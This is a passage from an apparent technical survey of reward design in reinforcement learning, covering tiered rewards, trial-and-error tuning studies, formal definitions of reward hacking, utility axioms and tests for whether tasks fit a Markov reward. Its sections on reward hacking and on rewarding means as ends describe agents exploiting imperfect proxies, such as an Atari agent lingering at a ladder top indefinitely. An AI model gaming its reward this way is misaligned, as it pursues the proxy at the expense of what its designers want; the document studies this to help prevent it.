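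For more than three tiers, Zhou and colleagues use rewards of zero or less, and each tier's reward must be below 1/(1 − γ) times the reward of the tier above. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 0, -0.1, -1.1, -11.1, -111.1 and -1,111.1 would work for six tiers. The guarantee is again Pareto-optimality, meaning that no other policy can do better on some tiers without doing worse on others, as measured by the probability that the agent has reached each tier by each time step.

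The construction rules out policies that are worse on every count, but it does not settle trade-offs between objectives. Zhou and colleagues ask whether a 5% better chance of reaching the goal is worth an 8% higher risk of hitting an obstacle, and they choose to be indifferent. The agent still has to pick a policy, and its choice depends on the exact reward values. Suppose the percentages are percentage points, the goal reward is 1 and the background reward is 0. If hitting an obstacle gives -0.5, the riskier policy's expected reward is 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01 higher, so the agent chooses it. If hitting an obstacle gives -1, the riskier policy's expected reward is 0.03 lower, so the agent chooses the safer one. Both obstacle values meet the condition, as would -5,000. A designer who cares about this trade-off still needs another method to decide how much added risk a better chance of reaching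 the goal is worth.

The experiments mainly measure how fast agents learn. In a grid where the agent must collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, Zhou and colleagues compared a six-tier reward with two alternatives. One gave -1 per step and +1 at the goal, and the other added potential-based shaping with the tiers as the potential. Agents learned fastest with the tiered reward. With the shaped reward, they learned orders of magnitude more slowly when their initial estimates were zero, because it gives a small bonus for staying within a tier, which discourages exploration. Optimistic initial estimates narrowed the gap, but agents still learned faster with the tiered reward.

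The tiered reward also led to the fastest learning in three maze tasks in which a neural network learned from images, though in one maze it started more slowly and the results varied widely between runs. Adding tiers usually helped, but in that maze performance fell with more than five. Neural networks train best when rewards are of moderate size, so Zhou and colleagues rescaled them to between -1 and 0. This left the rewards for the upper tiers so close to zero that the network could hardly distinguish them.

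### Tuning until the behaviour looks right

Most practitioners seem to choose rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, watch it, change the numbers and try again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. The method takes little effort and can reveal mistakes that nobody anticipated.

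To see how well it works, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to train an agent in a simple grid world. Most were doctoral students, and the rest were master's students, advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its task is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

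The participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry would have been enough, because every available algorithm could learn from it. All but one participant added other rewards anyway. The table compares the simple solution with one participant's choice.

| State | Simple solution | One participant's reward |
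|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | -1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | -0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

The best policy under the participant's values is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the values seem to rank the states sensibly. The agent collects 0.3 per step there and avoids the risk of walking to the food. In the smaller of the two grids, that walk can take nine steps, which gives the agent about a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way. It would then lose 1 per step until it got back to the water.

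53% of the participants submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. Most of these functions worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but not when they were in opposite ones, so a designer who tested only easy layouts would have missed the error. Booth and colleagues trace the failures mainly to grading each state by itself, which 83% of participants did. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over a run.

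The study also looked at whether people fit their rewards too closely to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried another that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With the DDQN algorithm, one participant's discarded rewards scored 138,092 and the final ones scored 1,031. Booth and colleagues used their own settings for this comparison instead of the participants', so it shows that the rewards transferred badly but doesn't show that participants chose badly for the set-up they were using.

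They found the same sensitivity in larger computer experiments. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them did the actual task, then changed one setting and ranked them again. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A low correlation is partly expected here, because a new discount factor also changes the task. But changing the learning rate, which leaves the task the same, gave a correlation of only 0.11. For 107 reward functions written by participants, correlations between the rankings from different pairs of algorithms ranged from -0.08 to 0.25.

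All of this comes from one small grid world with a known measure of success. Errors may be harder to notice in tasks where nobody can write down such a measure. Knox and colleagues recommend that designers use what they see in training only to improve how the reward measures outcomes, or to adjust shaping rewards kept separate from the true reward.

### How small errors change the ranking of policies

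Whichever method a designer uses, the reward values will probably be slightly wrong. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when it is safe to train an agent on an imperfect reward function, or proxy. The paper calls a proxy and the true reward function hackable if some policy has a strictly higher expected return than another under the proxy but a strictly lower one under the true reward function. If no such pair of policies exists, a policy change that raises the expected return under the proxy can never lower the expected return under the true reward function.

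Their main theorem shows that this safety is almost impossible to get. If the agent can use any stochastic policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same expected return. (The paper's abstract leaves out the case of identical rankings and requires one of the two to be constant.) So if neither reward is trivial and the proxy ranks policies differently from the true reward, the two will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

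Suppose the true value of a collision for the delivery robot is -50 and the designer writes -49. Over 1,000 steps, the fast policy (900 deliveries and 6 collisions) scores 600 with the true value and 606 with the proxy. The careful policy (700 deliveries and 1 collision) scores 650 and 651. With either value, the careful policy ranks first and idling, which scores 0, ranks last.

The robot can also choose at random at the start of each run, being careful with some probability and otherwise staying idle. This mixture scores the same as the fast policy when the probability of being careful is 92.3% under the true reward and 93.1% under the proxy. At any probability in between, the two reward functions rank the mixture and the fast policy in opposite orders. At 92.7%, for example, the mixture scores 602.6 and the fast policy 600 under the true reward, but under the proxy the mixture scores 603.5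 and the fast policy 606.

Skalse and colleagues use a similar argument for policies with memory, and a more complicated one for policies that depend only on the current state. Limiting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because the remaining policies still allow small adjustments in every direction.

The theorem doesn't apply to a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment. If the robot can only be fast, careful or idle, -49 and -50 rank its options identically. Even -40 is unhackable here, because it makes the fast and careful policies tie at 660 without reversing any pair. Skalse and colleagues prove that, on a finite set, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the proof's conditions, requiring that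 the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line.

Whether a designer can safely give several tasks the same reward value depends on what the tasks are truly worth. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a designer can safely round all three values to 1. If they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, the same rounding causes an error, because the robot will prefer cleaning the first two rooms to cleaning the third, which is worth more than both together.

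The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the misranked pair, or that the mistake will be serious. In the example with -49, choosing the fast policy over the mixture loses about 2.6 points out of 600. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and suggest ignoring differences below some threshold. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a definition under which almost every proxy fails can't pick out the reasonable ones.

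A narrower guarantee can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy under a repaired reward function. It proves that the repaired and true rewards do not rank these two policies in opposite ways.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

In some environments a small error does lead to the worst possible policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct one in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. It has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of -1, and a goal with a large reward M. The agent spends most of its time in the common state, where each attempt to move on to the means succeeds with a small probability ε. Moving on from the means takes the agent to the goal, and it then returns to the common state.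 It can also choose to stay in the common state or at the means. The agent maximises its average reward per step.

Marklund and colleagues don't give M and ε numerical values. If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends about 98% of its time in the common state and 1% in each of the others, so its average reward is 0.01 × (100 − 1)/1.02, or about 0.97. This is the best policy. The worst policy is to go to the means state and stay there, which gives an average reward of -1.

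Suppose the designer gives the means a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's, because agents have to pass through it. An agent that always moves on then averages about 1.03, while one that stays at the means averages 5. An agent trained on these rewards therefore stays at the means forever and gets the worst possible true reward.

| Policy | True average reward | Average with 5 for the means |
|---|---|---|
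| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the means | -1 | 5 |

A much smaller error is enough to cause the switch, which happens when the reward for the means exceeds εM/(1 + ε). Here that threshold is about 0.99, less than a hundredth of the reward for the goal.

Marklund and colleagues also treat the error as a mixture of the true reward and the value of each state, which includes the rewards an agent can expect later. They prove that any fixed share of value, however small, produces the worst policy once M is large enough and ε is small enough. With the numbers above, a share of about 2% is enough.

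The error is easy to make because the means is valuable as the only way to reach the goal. Potential-based shaping can use the same information safely, but a flat reward for being in the state is given again at every step the agent stays there. Of the 19 driving publications that Knox and colleagues audited, 13 rewarded means of this general kind, such as keeping to the centre of the lane.

Reward functions learned from people's choices can contain the same error. Someone may prefer one move to another because of where it will lead. If the learning method assumes that they judged only the immediate reward, it will treat the future benefit as a reward in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data from comparisons of single moves, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In their three-state example, this learned reward again produces the worst policy.

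The theorems about the worst policy cover only that example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble when an agent can't often return to highly rewarding states but can linger in unrewarding ones on the way. They point to agents that other researchers trained in 2018 to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with learned rewards. The player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key, which completes the level and ends the game. The learned reward function rewarded reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

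## The conditions under which one number per outcome is enough

Every method in the previous section assumes that the right reward values exist and only need to be found. Suppose the firm that runs the delivery robot says that no number of deliveries is worth a death. No finite penalty for a death can express this. With a penalty of a million, the robot should still accept a trip with a one-in-two-million risk of killing someone, and with a penalty of a billion it should accept a one-in-two-billion risk. Leaving deaths out of the reward function gives them a value of zero. An infinite penalty doesn't work either, because every policy with any chance of killing someone then has an expected return of minus infinity, so a one-in-a-billion risk scores the same as a certain death. A scalar reward therefore has to give every outcome a finite value.

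Whether these forced trade-offs are a defect depends on people's preferences. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences can be represented by giving each outcome one number and comparing the averages.

### The four axioms

Their theory is about lotteries, which give each outcome with some probability. The notation A ≽ B means a person likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B means they strictly prefer A, and A ∼ B means they are indifferent. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

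| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | The person can compare any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good. |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Preferences don't go round in circles. |
| Independence | For 0 < p < 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C | Mixing the same third option into both sides doesn't change which is better. |
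| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B for some p | Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle. |

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function assigns each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The function is unique apart from its units and zero point.

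A utility function for a finite list of outcomes can assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any outcome x in between, continuity implies that there is a probability p at which x is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Independence implies that a higher chance of the best outcome is always an improvement, so there is only one such p, and it is the utility of x.

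Independence also lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble. A fair coin toss between outcomes with utilities 0.9 and 0.7 becomes an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. Every lottery can be reduced this way to a single chance of the best outcome, equal to the lottery's average utility, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher chance. Asking people which collision risks they would accept, as in the previous section, uses the same method with different units.

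### From continuity to an exchange rate

The continuity axiom requires the penalty for a death to be finite. Let D be a successful delivery, I an idle step and X a death, with D ≻ I ≻ X.

1. By continuity, some probability p makes pD + (1 − p)X ∼ I.
2. This p can't be 1, because a certain delivery is better than idling, and it can't be 0, because a certain death is worse.
3. The units and zero point are free, so set u(D) = 1 and u(I) = 0. Indifference then means p + (1 − p)u(X) = 0.
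4. Therefore u(X) = −p/(1 − p), which is finite because p is less than 1.

A person who is indifferent at p = 0.999999 gives a death a utility of −999,999.

Someone who would rather idle at every p below 1 would need a u(X) lower than −p/(1 − p) for every such p. No number is low enough, because that expression falls without limit as p approaches 1. Yet this person can satisfy the other three axioms by always choosing the lower risk of death and comparing deliveries only when the risks are equal. This ranking is a lexicographic order, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a theory of such orders.

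Continuity implies only that some small enough risk of a death is acceptable in exchange for a delivery. Whether enough certain deliveries make up for a certain death depends on how utility adds up. If the utility of deliveries levels off, no number of them may offset a death. Undiscounted reward never levels off, because every delivery adds another 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless stream of deliveries is worth only 100, so it can't offset an immediate death at −999,999, but the robot will still take any risk of death below one in a million for a single delivery.

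Rejecting continuity can leave the lesser objective with almost no influence on decisions. Suppose a delivery robot puts avoiding deaths strictly ahead of making deliveries. If idling carries no risk and a trip has a one-in-ten-billion chance of killing someone, the robot never leaves its base, no matter what it could deliver. If idling is slightly more dangerous than moving, perhaps because people trip over an idle robot, it drives all day, but deliveries still play no part in the decision. They matter only when two risks are exactly equal, which rarely happens when risks are estimates. A firm that runs delivery robots at all probably doesn't have such preferences, whatever it says about the value of a life.

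This objection is much weaker when many policies have exactly the same risk. In the deterministic environments that Massiani and colleagues studied, several policies may be certain to avoid failure, and the choice among them can then depend on the less important objective.

In a particular environment, a large finite penalty can also lead to the same choices as a strict priority. Suppose the robot makes at most 1,000 deliveries per run, and the death risks of any two policies are either equal or at least one in a billion apart. With a penalty above a trillion, the safer policy always has the higher expected reward. A scalar reward can therefore select the policy the firm wants, even though no scalar can represent the firm's preferences over all conceivable lotteries.

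### Rewards that add up over time

A utility function scores whole runs, whereas a reward function scores single steps. Bowling and colleagues work out what a reward function requires beyond what a utility function does. They describe a run as a history, a sequence of observations and actions, and use four assumptions to make Sutton's reward hypothesis precise.

1. A goal is a preference over probability distributions of finite histories.
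2. A person prefers one policy to another if, from some step onwards, they always prefer the distribution of histories it has produced so far.
3. Maximising cumulative reward means having the higher expected sum from some step onwards. The reward and the discount may both depend on the latest observation and action.
4. The hypothesis is true if every goal has a reward and a discount that rank policies in the same way as the goal.

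Given these assumptions, the four utility axioms are already enough for a scalar reward. The reward for each step is simply the change in utility, u(history with the new step) − u(history without it). But this number can depend on everything that has happened so far, and computing it may take a perfect memory. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. With t·A for the prospect A preceded by the step t, it is

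1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

In terms of utility, this becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two prospects may shrink the gap between them, by a factor that depends only on the step. It can't widen the gap or reverse it.

Their theorem is that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a utility u, a reward r and a discount γ such that expected utility gives the preference and

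u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h. Applying the formula repeatedly gives the return from the first section, except that the discount can change from step to step. Most of the proof is short. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and define r(t) as the utility of the step t alone. The equation for the gap then turns into the formula. Conversely, if the formula holds, r(t) is the same whatever follows, so it cancels when two prospects begin with the same step.

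Suppose an idle step has a utility of 0 and one collision has −50, but two collisions have −150 because the city would then ban the robots. A collision on its own has a utility 50 lower than an idle step. After a first collision, the difference is 100, so γ would have to be 2. The firm's preferences satisfy the four utility axioms but not temporal γ-indifference. If the state records whether there has already been a collision, the first and second collisions are different steps and can have different rewards. Abel and colleagues found two kinds of task for which no Markov reward exists. One violates temporal γ-indifference, and the other conflicts with the assumption about policies.

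The theorem also holds when the designer observes things the agent doesn't, so the firm can penalise an injury that the robot's sensors missed.

The result depends on the four assumptions as well as the axioms. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call the assumption about policies natural but only one choice. Under it, a policy can be worse for ten thousand steps and still count as better, provided that it is ahead forever afterwards. Some designers would reject that. (David Abel is also one of the four people who proved the theorem.)

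### Limits on risk and penalties for variation

The firm in the previous section accepts one collision per 1,000 steps, and every trip has a 1% collision risk, so it wants the robot to drive on a tenth of its steps. The axioms imply that no penalty makes this the only optimal policy.

Always driving breaks the limit, so the firm prefers never driving. Mixing each policy with a 90% chance of never driving leaves never driving unchanged but turns always driving into a 10% chance of driving, which just meets the limit and delivers parcels. The firm now prefers this mixture to never driving, a reversal that the independence axiom forbids.

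The firm's preferences also violate continuity, which requires some gamble between the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one. The firm ranks driving on a tenth of steps first, never driving second and always driving last. Any gamble with a chance of always driving exceeds the limit, so the firm ranks it below never driving. If that chance is zero, the gamble is the same as driving on a tenth of steps, which the firm ranks above never driving.

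Bowling and colleagues show both failures with a task that has two actions and four histories. (Their printed example for continuity counts a history that meets the constraint as one that breaks it, but another history from the same task makes the example work.)

Designers who dislike risk sometimes subtract a multiple of the variance from the average return. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If both first rewards are equally likely, always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the designer subtracts three times the variance, these policies score 0.75 and 1, so the agent has to remember the first reward to follow the best policy. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to temporal γ-indifference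 and suggest adding the missing information to the state.

Their remedy can reproduce the best policy, but the variance penalty also violates independence. With the same penalty, a certain reward of 1 is better than a certain 0, but a fair coin toss between them scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than a certain 0. The designer would therefore turn down a chance of a gain that carries no risk of loss.

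A designer can express caution without this problem by using a utility that rises more slowly as deliveries increase, such as the square root of their number. This utility satisfies the four utility axioms, and the agent only needs to know its running total of deliveries. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) develops methods for agents that track such a total.

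### What each complaint denies

Complaints about scalar reward often sound alike but deny different things.

| Complaint | What it denies |
|---|---|
| Justice and mercy can't be compared. | Completeness |
| Risks less than one in a million apart count as equal. | Transitivity, because many such differences add up to one that matters |
| Average collisions must stay below a limit. | Independence and continuity |
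| Returns should have a low variance. | Independence |
| No number of deliveries is worth a death. | Continuity |
| A second collision is worse than the first. | Temporal γ-indifference, unless the state records the first |
| A collision costs as much as 5,000 deliveries, not 50. | None of the axioms |
| The designer can't work out what a collision costs. | None of the axioms, if there is a preference to find |

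The last two complaints are that the chosen scalar is wrong, or may be. In the CARLA driving reward, for example, about two metres of progress offset a serious crash, and a larger crash penalty would fix this. But no penalty would satisfy someone who rejects continuity, because no scalar represents their preferences.

Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people's choices often violate the utility axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is separate from how people behave when they pursue it. This answers the objection to the theorem, but it doesn't help a designer much, because they have to learn the goal from those same people's answers and choices.

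Whether a preference violates independence can depend on what counts as a lottery. Designers often add an entropy bonus, a reward for choosing actions at random, which makes a mixture of two equally good actions better than either alone. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own randomising, and entropy bonuses then follow from the axioms.

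Whether one number per outcome is enough can also depend on whose outcome the designer scores. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model a population of identical agents that all face the same situation in each generation. In 80% of generations, only agents that complete a task reproduce, and in the other 20%, only agents that follow a rule of conduct do. An agent that always does the task reproduces 80% of the time, while one that picks the task with 80% probability and the rule otherwise reproduces only 68% of the time. But a population that always does the task dies out the first time reproduction requires following the rule, and the mixed population grows fastest in the long run. A designer who scores each agent by its chance of reproducing would therefore always choose the task, while one who scores the population by its long-run growth would choose the mixture.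 Preferring the mixture to both pure choices would violate independence if the outcomes were those of a single agent, but not if the outcome is the growth of the whole population, which can still be scored with one number.

### The dispute over whether reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, argue that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their claim is about which abilities arise when an agent pursues a goal. They distinguish it from their co-author Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can express every goal. In their example, an agent gets a reward of +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help or even set up a company.

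Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the end of the game. It learned to balance influence on the board against territory without anyone setting their relative weights. A designer who rewards only the final goal doesn't have to assign values to the means of reaching it, and so avoids the error that Marklund and colleagues describe. When there are several final goals, Silver and colleagues point out that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of them, and that human feedback can supply goals that nobody knows how to write down.

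The rules of Go define a single final goal. The delivery firm cares about both parcels and lives, and it has no final score that converts one into the other. AlphaZero is therefore much stronger evidence for the claim about abilities than for any particular way of combining final goals.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective, and that weighted sums can miss good policies. Suppose the fast and careful policies from the first section (900 deliveries with 6 collisions, and 700 with 1) get the same results in every run, and a third, steady policy makes 770 deliveries with 3 collisions. Neither of the others beats the steady policy on both counts. But the steady policy outscores the careful one only if the collision penalty is below 35, and the fast one only if the penalty is above 43.3, so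 no weighted sum selects it.

How much this matters depends on what the designer wants to average. Using the fast policy in 40% of runs and the careful one in 60% gives 780 deliveries and 3 collisions on average, which is better than the steady policy. But 40% of those runs have 6 collisions, and they would be worth nothing if a run is worth its number of deliveries only when it has at most 3 collisions, and nothing otherwise.

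| Policy | Score each run, then average | Average the runs, then score |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 770 | 770 |
| 40% fast, 60% careful | 420 | 780 |

If each run is scored and the scores are then averaged, the resulting preferences satisfy the utility axioms, so a scalar reward at the end of the run can represent them if the state includes the running totals. Averaging the outcomes across runs before scoring them can violate the independence axiom, as the limit on average collisions did, and a scalar reward may then be unable to represent the preferences.

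In the related post *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that a scalar reward at the end of the run is possible. They object that such rare rewards make learning slow, and that an agent which needs the running totals anyway might as well learn from them directly. Both objections concern efficiency and don't rule out such a scalar.

Each side also claims to have the more general theory. Silver and colleagues treat problems with several objectives as special cases of reward maximisation. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a scalar is a vector of length one. They also recall Sutton saying after one of their talks in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". But a vector of rewards doesn't determine a choice by itself, and their own agents use a utility function to turn it into one number. The disagreement is therefore partly over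 whether this happens before or after the agent sees the separate rewards. If it happens after, the agent can adapt to new priorities without relearning everything, and can report what it gave up.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that the brain doesn't assign fixed relative values to outcomes, because food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one. This rules out a single set of values for all circumstances, but a fixed reward function can still account for hunger and thirst if they are part of the state.

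Their most practical argument is that a suitable scalar reward may exist even if nobody can build it. One can describe a squirrel as maximising a reward for survival, but an engineer still wouldn't know from that how to write a reward that produces squirrel-like behaviour. The utility theorem supports their argument because it starts from complete preferences and summarises those preferences in numbers. Abel and Ho point out that a reward of 7 means nothing until someone connects it to a preference.

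Bowling and colleagues give a procedure for constructing the reward, but it would require the designer to know a great deal. It sorts the possible steps by preference, then finds the break-even probability of a gamble for each one by repeatedly halving the range. With 1,000 combinations of observation and action, it has to evaluate about 2,000 items, because it also considers each step taken twice in a row. Finding each probability to within one in a million takes about 20 questions, or about 40,000 in all. Even that is too coarse if one of the outcomes is a death, since break-even probabilities of 99.9999% and 99.99999% imply penalties that differ by a factor of ten.

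Separate rewards can make the choice between objectives easier, though someone still has to make it. Someone who sees the results of the fast and careful policies and picks the careful one has decided only that avoiding a collision is worth more than 40 deliveries. They don't have to say whether it is worth 50 or 5,000. Vamplew and colleagues report that, in some of their experiments on avoiding side effects, a single-objective agent was much harder to tune to behave safely than a multi-objective one. They acknowledge that multi-objective learning generally needs more computation, and that the amount grows with the number of objectives.

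They also compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all available resources to make paperclips. Here they are criticising the choice of scalar, because the pebble reward gives no value to anything except pebbles. The criticism is still fair to make of Silver and colleagues, who suggest that many different rewards could produce intelligence but don't say which would be safe.

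More recent work tries to learn the trade-offs instead of having a designer state them. *LEMUR* (2026) learns a separate reward model for each person who gives feedback, then searches for an explicit compromise. Brennan and colleagues compare fixed weights on task and conduct with a policy that learns from how often people reward each choice in each situation. Because the fixed weights are the same in every situation, the agent becomes almost certain to choose the task once the task is valuable enough, even where people never reward that choice. A scalar reward that depended on the situation could avoid this. The learned policy eventually matches what people reward, but later training that rewards only the task can undo this match. These results come from a mathematical model and experiments with small neural networks.

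Brennan and colleagues also consider building in some prohibitions from the start. A prohibition can prevent a violation that would end the whole deployment, but experience can't correct a mistaken one. For example, a robot with a strict ban on driving near schools would never learn to make an exception for a child who needs an inhaler.

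## Testing whether a task can be written as a fixed reward

The four utility axioms and temporal γ-indifference determine which preferences a fixed reward can represent, but few designers could check their own preferences against five axioms. Designers can more easily say which behaviours are acceptable, or which of two behaviours is better. Several tests start from these judgements, and a designer can run them before choosing any reward values.

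### Three ways to state a task

Abel and colleagues describe a task in one of three ways, none of which uses numbers, and then ask whether any fixed reward matches the description. Suppose the delivery robot makes one trip every morning and one every afternoon, each by the north road or the south road. Its state records only the time of day, so it has four deterministic policies, NN, NS, SN and SS, where the first letter gives the morning road and the second gives the afternoon road.

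| Kind of task | What the designer states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable policies | Which policies are good enough | NS and SN are acceptable, NN and SS are not |
| Ordering of policies | Which policies are better than, worse than or as good as others | NS beats NN, and NN beats SS |
| Ordering of trajectories | The same for particular sequences of states and actions | Going north and then south today beats going north twice |

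Both kinds of ordering can be partial, so the designer doesn't have to compare everything.

When a task is defined by a set of acceptable policies, the test has a strict and a loose version. The strict version requires all acceptable policies to tie for the highest expected return, while the loose version only requires each of them to have a higher return than every unacceptable policy. If only SS is unacceptable, a reward of 1 for going north and 0 for going south passes the loose test, because NN earns 2 a day, NS and SN earn 1, and SS earns 0. No reward passes the strict test, because if NN and SN tie, the two roads are worth the same in the morning, and if NN and NS tie, they are worth the same in the afternoon, so SS ties as well.

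### A task that no fixed reward can express

Suppose people on both roads want half of each day free of robots, so NS and SN are acceptable but NN and SS are not. Let n₁ and s₁ be the rewards for going north and south in the morning, and n₂ and s₂ the rewards in the afternoon. Leaving out discounting, the daily totals are

NS = n₁ + s₂  SN = s₁ + n₂  NN = n₁ + n₂  SS = s₁ + s₂

so NS + SN = NN + SS, whatever the four rewards are. If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger. The task therefore fails even the loose test. Discounting multiplies n₂ and s₂ by the same factor, so it doesn't help.

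This is because the robot can freely combine optimal actions from different states. If NS and SN are both optimal, either road is optimal in both the morning and the afternoon, so NN and SS are optimal too. Abel and colleagues show that a task of this form cannot be expressed with any discount factor, however actions lead from state to state. In another of their examples, an agent in a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

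They prove that such tasks exist for all three kinds of description. Abel and Ho overstate the theorem in their 2026 overview by implying that every finite environment has such a task. But in an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest expresses any set of acceptable policies.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a simple rule for the strict test. The designer lists the acceptable actions in each state. A fixed reward can make exactly the acceptable policies optimal in every state if and only if those policies are exactly the ones that use only listed actions. In that case, a reward of 0 for listed actions and -1 for all others works. The road example fails because both lists contain both roads, so they also allow NN and SS. The rule also excludes tasks that require random behaviour. No fixed reward makes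 playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because if that mixture is optimal, so is always playing rock.

A single deterministic policy always passes this test. The firm could choose NS and reward going north in the morning and south in the afternoon, so that each road is quiet for half the day. The task was impossible to express only because it left the robot a choice, which the firm may not need. If the firm does need that choice, the state can record which road the robot took that morning. However, to reward one chosen policy, the designer must already know the right action in every state, which is usually what designers use reinforcement learning to find.

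### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

For larger tasks, Abel and colleagues use a linear program, a standard way to maximise a quantity subject to constraints that are all weighted sums. Under the strict test, it works as follows for a set of acceptable policies.

1. For each acceptable policy, compute how often it takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less because of discounting.
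2. Do the same for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state. Abel and colleagues call these policies the fringe.
3. Treat the reward for each action in each state as an unknown. A policy's expected return is then the sum of its visit counts multiplied by these unknowns.
4. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and every fringe policy to have a return at least ε lower.
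5. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible, keeping them within a range such as -1 to 1. If ε is above zero, these rewards express the task. Otherwise no fixed reward does.

If the firm accepts only NS, the fringe consists of NN and SS. Rewards of 1 for north in the morning and south in the afternoon, and -1 for the other two choices, give NS a daily total of 2 and both fringe policies 0, so ε is 2. If the firm accepts both NS and SN, the constraints require those two policies to tie and NN and SS to be at least ε below them. But the totals for NS and SN add up to the same amount as the totals for NN and SS, so ε can't be above zero, and the program reports that no suitable reward exists.

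The program can leave out unacceptable policies outside the fringe because changing the action in one state at a time can turn any policy into an optimal one, with each change improving the policy. If the starting policy is acceptable, every later policy is too, because the first change to an unacceptable policy would produce a fringe policy, which is worse. The optimal policy is therefore acceptable. If the starting policy is unacceptable, the changes must pass through the fringe to reach the optimal policy, so the starting policy is no better than some fringe policy and is worse than every acceptable one.

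This saves a lot of work. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, and each has eight neighbours. For two acceptable policies, the program needs to check at most 16 fringe policies instead of all 79 unacceptable ones. (The paper's bound on the size of the fringe leaves out the number of states, but the method is still efficient.)

When the designer ranks policies or trajectories, each comparison becomes one constraint. The time needed grows only polynomially with the length of the designer's list, but a full ranking can be too long to write out. Ten states and four actions give more than a million deterministic policies. The method also requires rewards that can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that if rewards are limited to a set of values such as 0 and 1, finding ones that satisfy a list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves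 every case efficiently.

The designer also has to know the probability of every move from state to state. Nobody knows these for a real street, so in practice the designer runs the program on a simplified model. A failure can still be informative if it points to something missing from the state, such as which road the robot took that morning.

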